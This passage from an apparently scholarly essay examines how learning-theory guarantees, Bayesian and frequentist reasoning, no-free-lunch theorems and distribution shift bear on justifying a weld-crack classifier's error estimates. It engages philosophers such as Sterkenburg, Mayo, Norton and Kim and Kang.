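Sterkenburg brings this in to get from a guarantee about the method to a claim about the hypothesis it selected. Someone who concludes from a low training error that the true error is probably low is using "probably" to describe a state of knowledge, and the guarantee contains no such probability. The conclusion needs an additional step, as does one drawn from a test on fresh photographs. Sterkenburg names Fisher's disjunction and Neyman's appeal to behaviour as candidates for this step but doesn't choose between them. For his argument, he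 accepts that such guarantees provide a justification.

In the pool of 1,000, Fisher's step leads to the wrong conclusion about 49 times in 50 when a classifier passes all 299 tests. The step seems compelling because a classifier without a low error has less than a one in twenty chance of passing, but the pool contains even fewer flawless candidates than flawed ones that pass. To rule out one side of the disjunction because it is improbable, one has to assume that the other side isn't much more improbable, which is an assumption about priors.

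Fisher could answer that his argument was not meant for this pool. In a passage quoted by Neyman, he wrote that the theory of inverse probability, which reasons from samples back to the probability of populations, "is founded upon an error". But he allowed what he called a trivial exception, for a population that is itself a sample from a larger collection whose make-up is accurately known. The supplier's pool is such a collection, so Fisher would have accepted the 2 per cent. Where the make-up of the larger collection is unknown, he held that probability is usually the wrong measure of confidence, and he ranked hypotheses by their *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. By that measure, 299 clean tests support a flawless classifier 20 times better than one that errs on 1 per cent of cases. The same factor of 20 appears in the Bayesian calculation, but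 Fisher declined to multiply it by a prior. That is defensible when no prior is available, but it leaves the manufacturer without a probability that the classifier is good.

### Severe tests and guilt by association

Mayo thinks that a test can provide evidence about a particular hypothesis without making it probable. In her chapter *Why Pearson Rejected Neyman-Pearson Philosophy* (1996), she attributes the complaint that Neyman and Pearson's methods fail to measure evidence largely to the philosophical view that a theory of inference must resemble deductive logic with degrees added. Scientists who use the methods do not find them unproductive.

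Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, use error probabilities to decide whether a hypothesis has passed a *severe* test, meaning one that would very probably have refuted the hypothesis if it were false. Suppose a classifier labels 299 test cases correctly. The claim that its true error is below 1 per cent then passes severely, because a classifier with a higher error would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of making a mistake. The same result is normally not a severe test of the claim that the classifier is flawless, since a classifier that errs once in a million cases would almost certainly have labelled all 299 correctly too. This agrees with Peirce, who allowed random samples to support conclusions about proportions but not the conclusion that exceptions never occur.

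No classifier in the pool of 1,000 has an error rate between zero and 1 per cent, so even the hypothesis that a classifier is flawless passes a severe test, though its posterior probability is only 2 per cent. Mayo has long objected to examples of this kind. In her view, the 2 per cent is the frequency of flawless classifiers among those drawn from this pool that pass the test, and she considers it a fallacy to treat that frequency as the strength of the evidence about one particular classifier. If the same classifier, with the same test record, had come from a pool in which half the candidates were flawless, its posterior would be 95 per cent, even though only the other candidates had changed.

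She is right that the test was equally probing in both cases. But the manufacturer also has to decide whether to install the classifier, and if it came at random from the supplier's pool, ignoring the pool would be expensive. Anyone who bet at even odds that such classifiers were flawless would lose nearly every time. Her objection is much stronger when the pool is chosen only afterwards. The engineers trained their own weld classifier rather than drawing it from a pool. They could compare it with all the classifiers their team has built, all those produced by the same learning procedure, or all those ever sold for inspecting welds, and each comparison would give a different base rate. Dagli gives the example of a coin. Coins of its weight have landed heads in 40 per cent of 20,000 tosses, and coins from its factory in 60 per cent of 10,000, so it is unclear which figure applies to its next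 toss.

### Where a prior comes from

Without a pool, a Bayesian can treat the prior as somebody's degree of belief. Suppose an engineer thinks that one candidate in ten is flawless and a plant manager thinks that one in 1,000 is. After the same 299 clean tests, the engineer will put the probability that the candidate is flawless at 69 per cent and the manager will put it at 2 per cent, and both will have reasoned correctly. Neyman regarded beliefs as a personal matter and thought it useless to regulate them "by any dogmatic formula". A personal prior is a poor basis for a figure that the manufacturer may have to defend to an insurer or a court, unless everyone involved accepts the prior beforehand.

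Harold Jeffreys, the leading Bayesian of Neyman's day, postulated that there is a unique reasonable degree of belief for each body of evidence. For someone who knows nothing relevant, an obvious choice is to treat all possibilities as equally probable, but the result depends on how one describes them. Suppose the engineers are sure that a classifier's true error is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, but know nothing more. They could spread their belief evenly over that range, or over the average number of photographs per error, which is then between 20 and 200.

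| Probability that the true error is below 1% | Even over error rates | Even over photographs per error |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 11% | 56% |
| After 299 clean tests | 78% | 93% |
| After 1,000 clean tests | over 99% | over 99% |

Both priors express the same ignorance, yet they differ by a factor of five before testing begins. The tests gradually bring them together, as Bayesians usually reply, and this is a fair answer when there are many photographs. It fails when a prior gives a possibility zero probability, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

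An even-handed prior can also prevent learning altogether. Dagli shows this with two objects that may or may not have some property, and the same argument applies to two test photographs. The classifier can get both right, only the first, only the second, or neither. If all four outcomes are equally probable, a correct first answer leaves the probability of a correct second answer at one half. If the engineers instead give equal probability to zero, one and two correct answers, a correct first answer raises that probability to two-thirds.

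Giving the same prior to all 2^1,024 hypotheses counted earlier blocks learning in the same way. A Bayesian who wants to learn which inputs are cracked must therefore expect some patterns more than others before seeing any labels. The universal prior that some theorists propose is also an expectation about the world, because it favours rules with short programs.

### When the two approaches agree

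For the error rate of one fixed classifier, the choice is easier, because the possible values are simply the numbers from 0 to 1. Take a prior that spreads belief evenly over them. If the true error is p, the classifier passes m tests with probability (1 − p)^m. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior density of (m + 1)(1 − p)^m, and adding up the density below a limit ε gives

P(true error < ε | m clean tests) = 1 − (1 − ε)^(m + 1)

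The corresponding figure without a prior is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the probability that a classifier with a true error of exactly ε would have failed at least one test. The uniform prior has the same effect as one more clean test.

| Claim, after 299 clean tests | Chance that a classifier at the limit would have failed | Posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| True error below 1% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| True error below 0.5% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
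| True error below 0.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The two methods also agree when the test finds errors. For the weld classifier's 20 errors in 1,000, both give a 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate of about 2.9 per cent. So people who read a confidence level as the probability that the hypothesis holds are often close to a correct Bayesian answer, provided they would accept the uniform prior.

A uniform prior over the true error gives a probability of 1 per cent to an error below 1 per cent, and 50 per cent to an error above one half, which is worse than a coin toss. This is too pessimistic for a product that competent engineers have already trained and checked. It is too optimistic for the supplier's pool, where only one candidate in 1,000 has an error below 1 per cent, and there it yields a posterior probability of 95 per cent when the correct figure is 2 per cent.

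A change in the engineers' plans also affects the error rate but not the Bayesian probability. For example, extending the planned 299 tests to 473 after one failure raises their risk of a wrong acceptance above the intended 5 per cent. With a uniform prior, one failure in 473 tests gives a probability of about 95 per cent that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, whatever the engineers intended, because the terms that depend on their plan cancel in Bayes' rule. Critics of Neyman's approach find it odd that evidence should depend on samples that nobody drew. His defenders can reply that a manufacturer has good reason to care whether its supplier would have stopped testing as soon as the results looked good.

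### When every candidate is false

A posterior divides belief among the hypotheses under consideration, and the shares always add up to 100 per cent, even if none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the engineers consider only two values for a classifier's true error, 1 per cent and 5 per cent, and think them equally probable. The true error is 3 per cent, and the classifier makes 30 errors in 1,000 tests. That result is about 3,900 times as probable under 5 per cent as under 1 per cent, so Bayes' rule gives the 5 per cent hypothesis a posterior of 99.97 per cent. More tests would typically make the engineers even more certain of that false hypothesis.

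Dagli states the condition that the engineers have violated. Bayesian updating eventually favours the true chance hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list with a positive prior and the cases are i.i.d. A list that omits the true hypothesis is van Fraassen's bad lot in probabilistic form. For the error rate, this is easily fixed by listing every value from 0 to 1. But there is no such complete list of the features of a photograph that the classifier might respond to, and an explanation that nobody has thought of gets no prior.

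The engineers could discover their mistake by asking how surprising 30 errors would be under each hypothesis. With a true error of 5 per cent, 30 or fewer errors in 1,000 would occur in about one sample in 800. With a true error of 1 per cent, 30 or more would occur in about one sample in five million. Either something very rare has happened or both hypotheses are false, so the engineers can reasonably suspect that the true hypothesis is not on their list. This argument, known as Fisher's disjunction, needs no prior over the alternatives here because the engineers use it only to reject the hypotheses on the list, not to say which other hypothesis is probably true.

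## Whether the guarantees assume what they are meant to show

Hume argued that no chain of reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones, yet a PAC bound is a mathematically proved statement about unobserved cases. If Hume was right, something in the premises must already connect the two. One candidate is the hypothesis class, since a learning procedure can return a good hypothesis only if its designers included one. Another is the i.i.d. assumption that past and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If these premises only restate the uniformity of nature, the bounds leave Hume's problem unsolved and shift it to justifying the premises.

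### Three unlabelled inputs

Suppose the engineers again reduce each photograph to ten yes/no features, and the inspectors have labelled all but three of the 1,024 possible inputs. A learning procedure returns a hypothesis that labels the remaining three cracked, sound and sound. If every input has one correct label, the three have eight possible labellings.

| Errors on the three inputs | Number of labellings | Share of answers wrong |
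|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The average error over the eight labellings is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2

Any other hypothesis would produce the same table, because four of the eight labellings agree with its answer for each unseen input and four disagree. Every learner's error on unseen inputs, averaged over the labellings, is therefore one half. With u unseen inputs there are 2^u labellings, and the same argument applies to each input separately.

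Learners that adapt as they go do no better. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone guesses on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and may base each guess on what happened on earlier mornings. There are 128 possible strategies and eight possible histories. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

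These are small cases of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. On his reading, choosing the learner with the fewest cross-validation errors has no more justification than choosing the one with the most. His claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the labels, not about how well the two choices work in practice.

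The theorems are consistent with the PAC bounds, which hold for every distribution and therefore for every labelling, because a PAC bound compares the returned hypothesis with the best one in its class. Suppose someone labels all 1,024 inputs by tossing a coin, and the class contains only the 20 one-feature rules. The best of the 20 will typically be wrong on about 47 per cent of the inputs. A procedure that gets within a few percentage points of that meets its guarantee, even though its hypothesis is about as accurate as guessing.

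The weak point in Wolpert's reading is the equal weight he gives to every labelling. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early response by Rao and colleagues, who said that such a weighting describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". The weighting also isn't neutral, because someone who gives all 2^1,024 labellings equal probability is about 99.9 per cent certain, before seeing any welds, that between 45 and 55 per cent of the possible inputs are cracked. Wolpert answered that one could also average over all the ways of weighting the labellings, and that as many of these weightings favour one learner as another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this average needs a justification too. They think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he claims that the learners are equivalent.

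A weaker theorem holds without assuming that all labellings are equally probable. Suppose a learner trains on at most 512 random draws from the 1,024 equally likely inputs, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average true error is at least a quarter. Its expected error must therefore be at least a quarter on some particular labelling. A rival that ignores the photographs and always returns that labelling would make no errors there. The proof uses the averaging only to show that such a labelling exists.

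So every learner fails on some problem that another learner could handle. Each has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some patterns over others, and fails where that bias is wrong. This limits every learner, but it does not imply that all learners are equally good.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this restriction but deny that it discredits the standard procedures. The theorems apply to learners whose only input is data. Empirical risk minimisation, which returns a hypothesis with the fewest training errors, also needs a hypothesis class, Bayes' rule needs a prior, and cross-validation needs a list of learners to compare. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such an input a *model*, and they ask whether the procedure makes good use of the model it is given.

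Their version of the finite-class bound answers that question for empirical risk minimisation. With m training cases, the expected true error of the returned hypothesis exceeds the lowest true error in the class by at most

√(ln|H| / (2m))

With the 20 one-feature rules and 1,000 photographs, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 5 per cent of cases, so that its mirror image, which always gives the opposite answer, is wrong on 95 per cent. A procedure that minimises training errors then has an expected true error of at most 8.9 per cent, while one that maximises them has an expected true error of at least 91.1 per cent. Calling the two procedures equally justified ignores the difference between approaching the best rule in the class and approaching the worst. If all 20 rules were wrong about half the time, both procedures would be nearly useless, but Sterkenburg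 and Grünwald know of no condition under which the maximiser provably does better than the minimiser with the same class.

They give a similar result for a simple form of cross-validation, in which the learners train on half of the photographs and the one that does best on the other half is chosen. With 100 learners and 1,000 photographs, the chosen learner's expected error is at most 6.8 points above that of the best learner. The designers could therefore compare many learners without loosening the bound much.

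This is a *model-relative* justification. If the designers have reason to think that their class contains a good hypothesis, they also have reason to trust the procedure they use with it. But their belief about the class presumably rests on an earlier induction from experience of other welds, which has assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this threatens an endless regress, and that the question of an absolute justification comes down to Hume's original problem. They also admit that the procedure is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning, where a network's bias comes partly from its architecture and partly from how people train it.

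Sterkenburg is not greatly troubled by the regress and connects his attitude with Peirce. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Peirce thought that writing down a question about an assumption is not enough to create the kind of doubt that should start an inquiry. People begin with beliefs they don't actually doubt and try to improve them. This is reasonable advice, but it applies only to assumptions that nobody has a specific reason to question. The engineers have such a reason to question any class that includes rules about chalk marks, because inspectors may chalk the cracked welds in one plant and not in another.

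### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

Even if the class has to come from prior knowledge, the designers might still use learning theory to decide what sort of class to choose. Sterkenburg (2025) argues that they should choose a simple one if they can, because simplicity helps them get what they already want, a procedure that is good relative to their prior knowledge. He measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. The designers take a good procedure to be one with a PAC guarantee. Such a procedure exists only if they can express their knowledge as a class of finite VC dimension, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls.

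However, a simple class may contain no hypothesis with low error. The table below uses invented values for the lowest error in each class, and its last two columns add the margin from the finite-class bound to those values.

| Class | Lowest true error in the class | Limit on expected error, 1,000 photographs | Limit on expected error, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 one-feature rules | 12% | 15.9% | 13.2% |
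| 2^20 rules | 2% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| All 2^1,024 rules | 0% | 59.6% | 18.8% |

The smallest class has the smallest margin but not the lowest limit, because even its best rule makes many errors. The margins come from the theory, but the lowest error in each class depends on the welds, and the designers can only estimate it from what they know. For this reason, Sterkenburg says that prior knowledge restrains the push towards simplicity.

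In a 2026 follow-up, Sterkenburg extends the argument to designers who can't settle on one class. They can rank several classes by capacity, add a penalty to each hypothesis's training error that is larger for richer classes, and choose the hypothesis with the lowest total. This procedure, called *structural risk minimisation*, sometimes prefers a hypothesis that makes more training errors because it comes from a simpler class. Sterkenburg presents this preference as a rule of method and does not claim that the truth is simple or that simplicity is valuable for its own sake.

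Sterkenburg also does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. His argument is about classes of hypotheses, and the complexity of a single rule depends on the language that describes it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that Occam's razor ought to help scientists find the true theory, and that arguments from learning theory concern only prediction. Sterkenburg accepts this limit on what learning theory covers. The limit matters less to a manufacturer, which needs accurate answers about welds rather than a theory of them.

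The philosopher Kino Zhao raised a different difficulty, which is that no general procedure can compute whether the VC theorem applies. For example, if the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, any computer program can be used to define a class of rules. The class contains every rule that calls a finite set of inputs cracked, provided that the program is still running after as many steps as the highest number in the set. If the program eventually stops, the class can label only a limited number of inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is finite. Otherwise, its VC dimension is infinite. A general test for finite VC dimension would therefore show which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

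The result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the theorem will provide a universal rule for justified induction, but less so for designers, who don't usually choose classes of this kind. For example, they know that a network whose parameters fit into N bits has a VC dimension of at most N.

### Kim and Kang's charge of circularity

The designers choose the hypothesis class, but they have much less control over whether the cases are i.i.d. Kim and Kang argue that relying on the i.i.d. assumption makes PAC learning of a true probability circular, because the premises already contain a claim about what the machine is supposed to learn.

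Kim and Kang's example is the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened so far. A forecast is wrong if it differs from the true probability for that day. But we can't tell the true probability from the weather, because it can rain whether that probability is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. To count its errors, the machine would need the probabilities it is trying to learn. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this problem by taking the true probability to be the same at every stage, which is a claim about the target. Kim and Kang present the proof as circular. If the samples are i.i.d., the target is PAC learnable, and if it is PAC learnable, the machine can compute its error. But being able to compute the error is equivalent to assuming that the samples are i.i.d.

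This difficulty doesn't arise for the weld classifier because its target is a label, which an inspector can supply by examining the weld. The engineers counted 20 errors by comparing 1,000 answers with their labels, and didn't need to know the true probability that any photograph showed a crack. Kim and Kang restrict their theorem to targets that are probabilities, so it doesn't apply to the usual guarantee for a classifier.

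They could reply that the classifier's true error is also a probability, and that the engineers want to learn it. The i.i.d. assumption presupposes a single true error for all the draws, but it leaves the value open, and the engineers need the test results to narrow it down. Twenty errors in 1,000 gave an upper limit of 2.9 per cent, whereas 200 errors would have given about 22 per cent. Kim and Kang say that the data play no part in a PAC derivation, because the bound holds whatever the machine has recorded. This is true of the general formula, but the limit that the engineers calculate with it depends on the test results.

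The proof also has a gap. Kim and Kang say that a PAC-learnable target has a computable error "by definition", but their definition requires only that the machine probably return a hypothesis with low error. The machine needn't be able to compute that error, and in ordinary PAC learning it can't, because it doesn't know the distribution.

Their standard of success is also far stricter than that of PAC learning. To learn a true probability in their sense, a machine must prove that its estimates will converge to the exact value, and it must assign this convergence probability 1. They argue that a machine with any less assurance must allow that it could be wrong infinitely often. A PAC bound allows for a margin ε and a risk δ. A manufacturer that wants fewer than 3 errors per 100 welds for the next ten years does not need a proof about infinitely many stages.

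Kim and Kang do describe a case that meets their standard. They imagine a record of every sentence people have used up to some date, and they take the probability of a sentence to be its frequency in the record. A machine that has the whole record can derive this frequency by counting. The example avoids Hume's problem because the population contains no unobserved cases to infer. They acknowledge that no real machine has such a record and that the result doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet.

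They are right that no finite record entails the i.i.d. assumption. Even a record that looks perfectly random is compatible with a change in the welds tomorrow. But a record can count strongly against the assumption. Suppose the engineers had decided in advance to compare the last 100 test photographs with the other 900, and had found all 20 errors in the last 100. If the draws were i.i.d., the chance of that would be less than one in 10^20.

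A guarantee that depends on the assumption can still be informative. An engineer can calculate the load that a bridge will carry if the steel meets its specification, and the calculation is useful even though it proves nothing about the steel. Similarly, the bounds show that 370 photographs are enough for one class and that another may need 15 billion, which nobody could have learned from the i.i.d. assumption alone. Kim and Kang themselves call PAC learning highly valuable in practice because people can use it to work out how many samples they need. Their argument shows that the guarantee is conditional, which its defenders already accepted, but not that it is circular.

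### Local facts and universal rules

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general principle behind all inductions. In his *material theory of induction*, an induction is justified by facts about its particular subject. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so probably all of them do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, but nobody should conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because samples of a chemical element generally share their melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

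Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a related criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every induction may require some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions require the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that someone is the mother of everyone. On this view, the engineers have to defend the claim that the camera, the lighting and the steel in plant A will stay as they were during the tests, rather than the uniformity of nature. They can check at least some of this.

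Norton's approach also weakens Kim and Kang's point that a record of observations can't establish the i.i.d. assumption, because the engineers may have other evidence for it. Suppose the manufacturer keeps an archive of 50,000 photographs and uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 for the inspectors to label. The evidence that these are random draws from the archive comes from how the generator works, not from the labels.

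However, facts about generators and cameras rest on earlier inductions, so the regress returns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton has escaped it. Samir Okasha, another philosopher they discuss, is less worried by the regress than by relying on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. His view is reasonable for practical decisions. If the manufacturer learns from the maintenance log that nobody has changed the lamp, it has more reason to expect stable photographs. Hume would still ask why a record of the past should justify expectations about tomorrow, and Norton's theory gives no answer that would satisfy him.

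*Universal induction* is an attempt to do without local facts. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a predictor should consider every computer program that could have generated the observations and give a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L. It drops each program that contradicts the observations and predicts the outcome with the most remaining weight. If a program of K bits generates the observations, the predictor will make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight and the true program's weight of 2^−K always remains. This proof doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption.

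But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Defenders correctly reply that changing the language alters every program's length by at most the same amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, but a translator can be of any length. Someone could design a language in which the engineers' classifier takes 1,010 bits and the contrary classifier, which gives the opposite answer on every new photograph, takes 10. The prior would then favour the contrary classifier by a factor of 2^1,000, and no photograph in the record could reduce that factor. Nobody would choose such a language, but that is because people already think they know which patterns are natural. Sterkenburg also doubts that this approach provides an objective measure of simplicity.

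Another problem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some sequences that another computable predictor gets entirely right. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its prediction. Any method that people could use instead of Solomonoff's is therefore again subject to a no-free-lunch theorem.

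### What a test on fresh cases still assumes

A held-out test avoids the assumptions about the hypothesis class, because the limit it gives doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from. The engineers don't need a reason to believe the class contained a good hypothesis. They can therefore leave aside the regress about what justifies the model if they have enough labelled photographs.

Wolpert's average does not undermine the test's guarantee. Suppose there are vastly more possible inputs than photographs. For every labelling of those inputs, at least 95 per cent of random test samples lead to a correct upper limit on the true error. Yet someone who gives all labellings equal probability will expect the classifier to be wrong on half of the untested inputs, even after it has answered 980 of 1,000 correctly. On that weighting, a classifier has less than one chance in 10^259 of getting at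 least 980 right on 1,000 different inputs, so anyone who accepts it must put such a score down to luck. Both calculations are right, since the 95 per cent is a probability about samples, while the expectation of one half depends entirely on the prior. The engineers can use the guarantee without weighting the labellings at all. They need a weighting only if they want the probability that this particular classifier is good, and even then they have no reason to choose one that makes learning impossible.

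The test still relies on the i.i.d. assumption. A random number generator can supply independent draws from an existing archive, but not from the photographs the classifier will be used on, because most of those don't exist yet.

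## How test samples must relate to intended applications

Suppose the manufacturer installs the weld classifier in both plants, and plant B supplies 40 per cent of the photographs in use. In the tests, the classifier was wrong on 1 per cent of the photographs from plant A and 11 per cent of those from plant B. If these rates persist, its expected error in use is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%

The measured 2 per cent and its upper limit of 2.9 per cent hold only for the nine-to-one mixture in the test sample. Every PAC bound likewise holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. A claim about use needs the further premise that the photographs in use come from the same distribution, or differ from it in a way the engineers can allow for. Valiant's invariance assumption is a loose form of this premise.

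### Independence and exchangeability

The i.i.d. assumption requires samples to be independent and to come from the same distribution, and either condition can fail alone. A slowly fading lamp changes the distribution, even if photographs taken on different days remain independent. Photographs of one seam can share a distribution yet depend on each other. Suppose the engineers photograph only 50 seams, 20 times each. If the classifier is either right about all 20 photographs of a seam or wrong about all 20, its 20 errors in 1,000 amount to one error in 50. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is then 9.1 per cent instead of 2.9.

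It is often enough to assume that cases are *exchangeable*, which is weaker than assuming they are i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every permutation, so the order in which they appear makes no difference to their probability. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Campi (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency*, illustrates the difference with Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. The sequence red, white, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. Each draw on its own is as likely to be red as white, but the draws aren't independent, because each red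 ball drawn makes further red balls more likely.

Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that exchangeable cases also arise when chance picks one of several i.i.d. sources. For example, a manager might toss a coin to decide whether all the photographs, for testing and for use, will come from plant A or plant B. The probability of an error on any photograph is 6 per cent before the toss, but afterwards the error rate is either 1 per cent or 11 per cent for all of them, depending on the plant. The test sample is a good guide to which rate applies, provided that the same toss decides where the photographs in use come from.

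Exchangeability supports a prediction without assuming a fixed true error. If the 1,000 test photographs and the next 1,000 in use are exchangeable, each error among the 2,000 is equally likely to fall in either group. If there were 53 errors in total, the chance of 20 or fewer falling in the test group would be below 5 per cent. The engineers saw 20, so they can predict with 95 per cent confidence that the next 1,000 photographs will produce at most 32 errors.

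This is still a strong assumption. Shafer reports in his Abstracta comments that data sets people use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers routinely shuffle them first. Shuffling makes the training photographs exchangeable with the test photographs, but it can't make either group exchangeable with next year's photographs. Campi also considers sequences in which only whole blocks can change places. If plant A always welds a pipe, then a flange, then a bracket, the engineers could treat each set of three as a single case.

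### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of the test sample and the intended application. It helps to ask what has changed and what has stayed the same.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In inputs ("covariate shift") | How often each sort of photograph turns up | The probability of a crack, given the photograph | The plant takes more orders for thick plate, which looks different in photographs |
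| In label frequencies ("label shift") | How often welds are cracked | What cracked and sound welds look like | A bad batch of welding rods doubles the share of cracked welds |
| In the relation between input and label | The probability of a label, given the photograph | Possibly the photographs themselves | A new standard counts shallow cracks that inspectors used to pass |

Label shift can change a classifier's overall error rate even if its error rate on each type of weld stays the same. Suppose it misses 30 per cent of cracked welds and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of sound ones. With 5 per cent of welds cracked, its overall error rate is about 2 per cent. If the share of cracked welds doubles to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 3.5 per cent.

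A new inspection standard is harder to notice, because the camera keeps producing the same sort of pictures. If 4 per cent of welds have shallow cracks, and the new standard rejects these welds where the old one counted them as sound, the error could rise from 2 to 6 per cent.

Real changes don't always fit one row of the table. If each photograph reveals which plant it came from, a change in the plants' shares shifts only the inputs. Otherwise, the relation between photographs and cracks may change as well. For example, if only plant A's inspectors chalk suspect welds, a missing mark suggests a sound weld in plant A but not in plant B. As plant B's share grows, the same unmarked photograph becomes more likely to show a crack.

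Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* lists, among the concerns of safety engineers, distribution shift, samples that never covered the problem, and rare events that samples are likely to miss. A kind of weld that accounts for one photograph in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. Its absence doesn't invalidate the limit on the overall error, because such rare welds hardly affect that error. But the absence matters if these welds become common later, because the engineers will have no test results for them.

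### Reweighting the test sample

When the engineers know how the mixture will change, they can give each test photograph a weight, which is the share of its plant in use divided by its share in the sample. For plant A that is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and for plant B it is 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted error is then

(9 × 2/3 + 11 × 4) / 1,000 = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

This recovers the 5 per cent without new photographs, but the estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 100 photographs from plant B. If the engineers planned the split in advance, they can calculate an upper limit for each plant with 97.5 per cent confidence, which is 1.9 per cent for A and 18.8 per cent for B. Combining these limits in the new proportions gives an upper limit of 8.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

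The method requires knowing what proportion of the photographs will come from each plant in use. Every additional ten percentage points from plant B add one point to the error, so if its share is 60 per cent, the error is 7 per cent. The sample must also contain every kind of case that will occur. If a third plant supplied no test photographs, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Finally, the classifier must do as well on new photographs from each plant as it did on the tested ones, which is no longer true if plant B changes its lamps.

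Statisticians have extended reweighting to shifts that don't divide the cases into two groups. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) summarises a method by Tibshirani and colleagues that weights each case by the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability in the sample. The method requires that the relation between input and label stay the same and that the ratio be known or closely approximated, which is difficult for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat label shift similarly, assuming that cracked and sound welds each look as they did in the sample.

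### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Sometimes the engineers can't say which photographs will become more common, but can limit how much the distribution will change. *Total variation* measures such a change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. The cases that the classifier gets wrong are one such set, so its error can rise by no more than the total variation distance. Moving from 10 to 40 per cent plant B photographs changes no probability by more than 30 percentage points. Hence

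error in use ≤ 2% + 30% = 32%

(Starting from the upper limit of 2.9 per cent instead of the measured 2 per cent gives 32.9 per cent.) The bound is safe but far above the 5 per cent that reweighting gave, because it has to cover every change of that size. One such change is the arrival of a plant C that supplies 30 per cent of the photographs, all of which the classifier gets wrong. If the other 70 per cent kept the old mixture, the error would be 0.7 × 2% + 30%, or 31.4 per cent. So the bound is loose for engineers who know only the plants' shares will change, but almost exact for someone who knows nothing about the new photographs.

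Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, wanted a bound that reflects the errors a particular hypothesis class can make. They call the distribution of the labelled cases the *source* and that of the intended application the *target*. Their first theorem resembles the bound above, with a separate term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two. Because their measure of distance is twice the total variation, the theorem would allow an error rate of up to 62 per cent for the welds even if no labels differed. They object to this measure because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences between the two distributions of inputs that have no bearing on the errors of any hypothesis in the class.

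Their second theorem replaces this distance. Suppose the class has VC dimension d, and someone draws m′ unlabelled inputs from the source and m′ from the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

The *source error* is the ordinary true error on the distribution that supplied the labels.

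The *divergence* is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs on which the pair disagrees. The theorem uses an estimate of it from the unlabelled samples. Two of the length rules, which call a weld cracked when its longest dark line exceeds some cut-off, disagree on photographs whose longest line falls between their cut-offs. If the longest line is 3 to 8 millimetres in 5 per cent of the test photographs and 17 per cent of those in use, and no other interval shows a bigger difference, half the divergence is 12 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues also suggest approximating a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. More mistakes by the classifier indicate a smaller divergence.

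The square-root term allows for error in estimating the divergence from samples. The length rules have VC dimension 1, so with 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each distribution and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 19 percentage points. With a million photographs from each, it would be 2.3 points.

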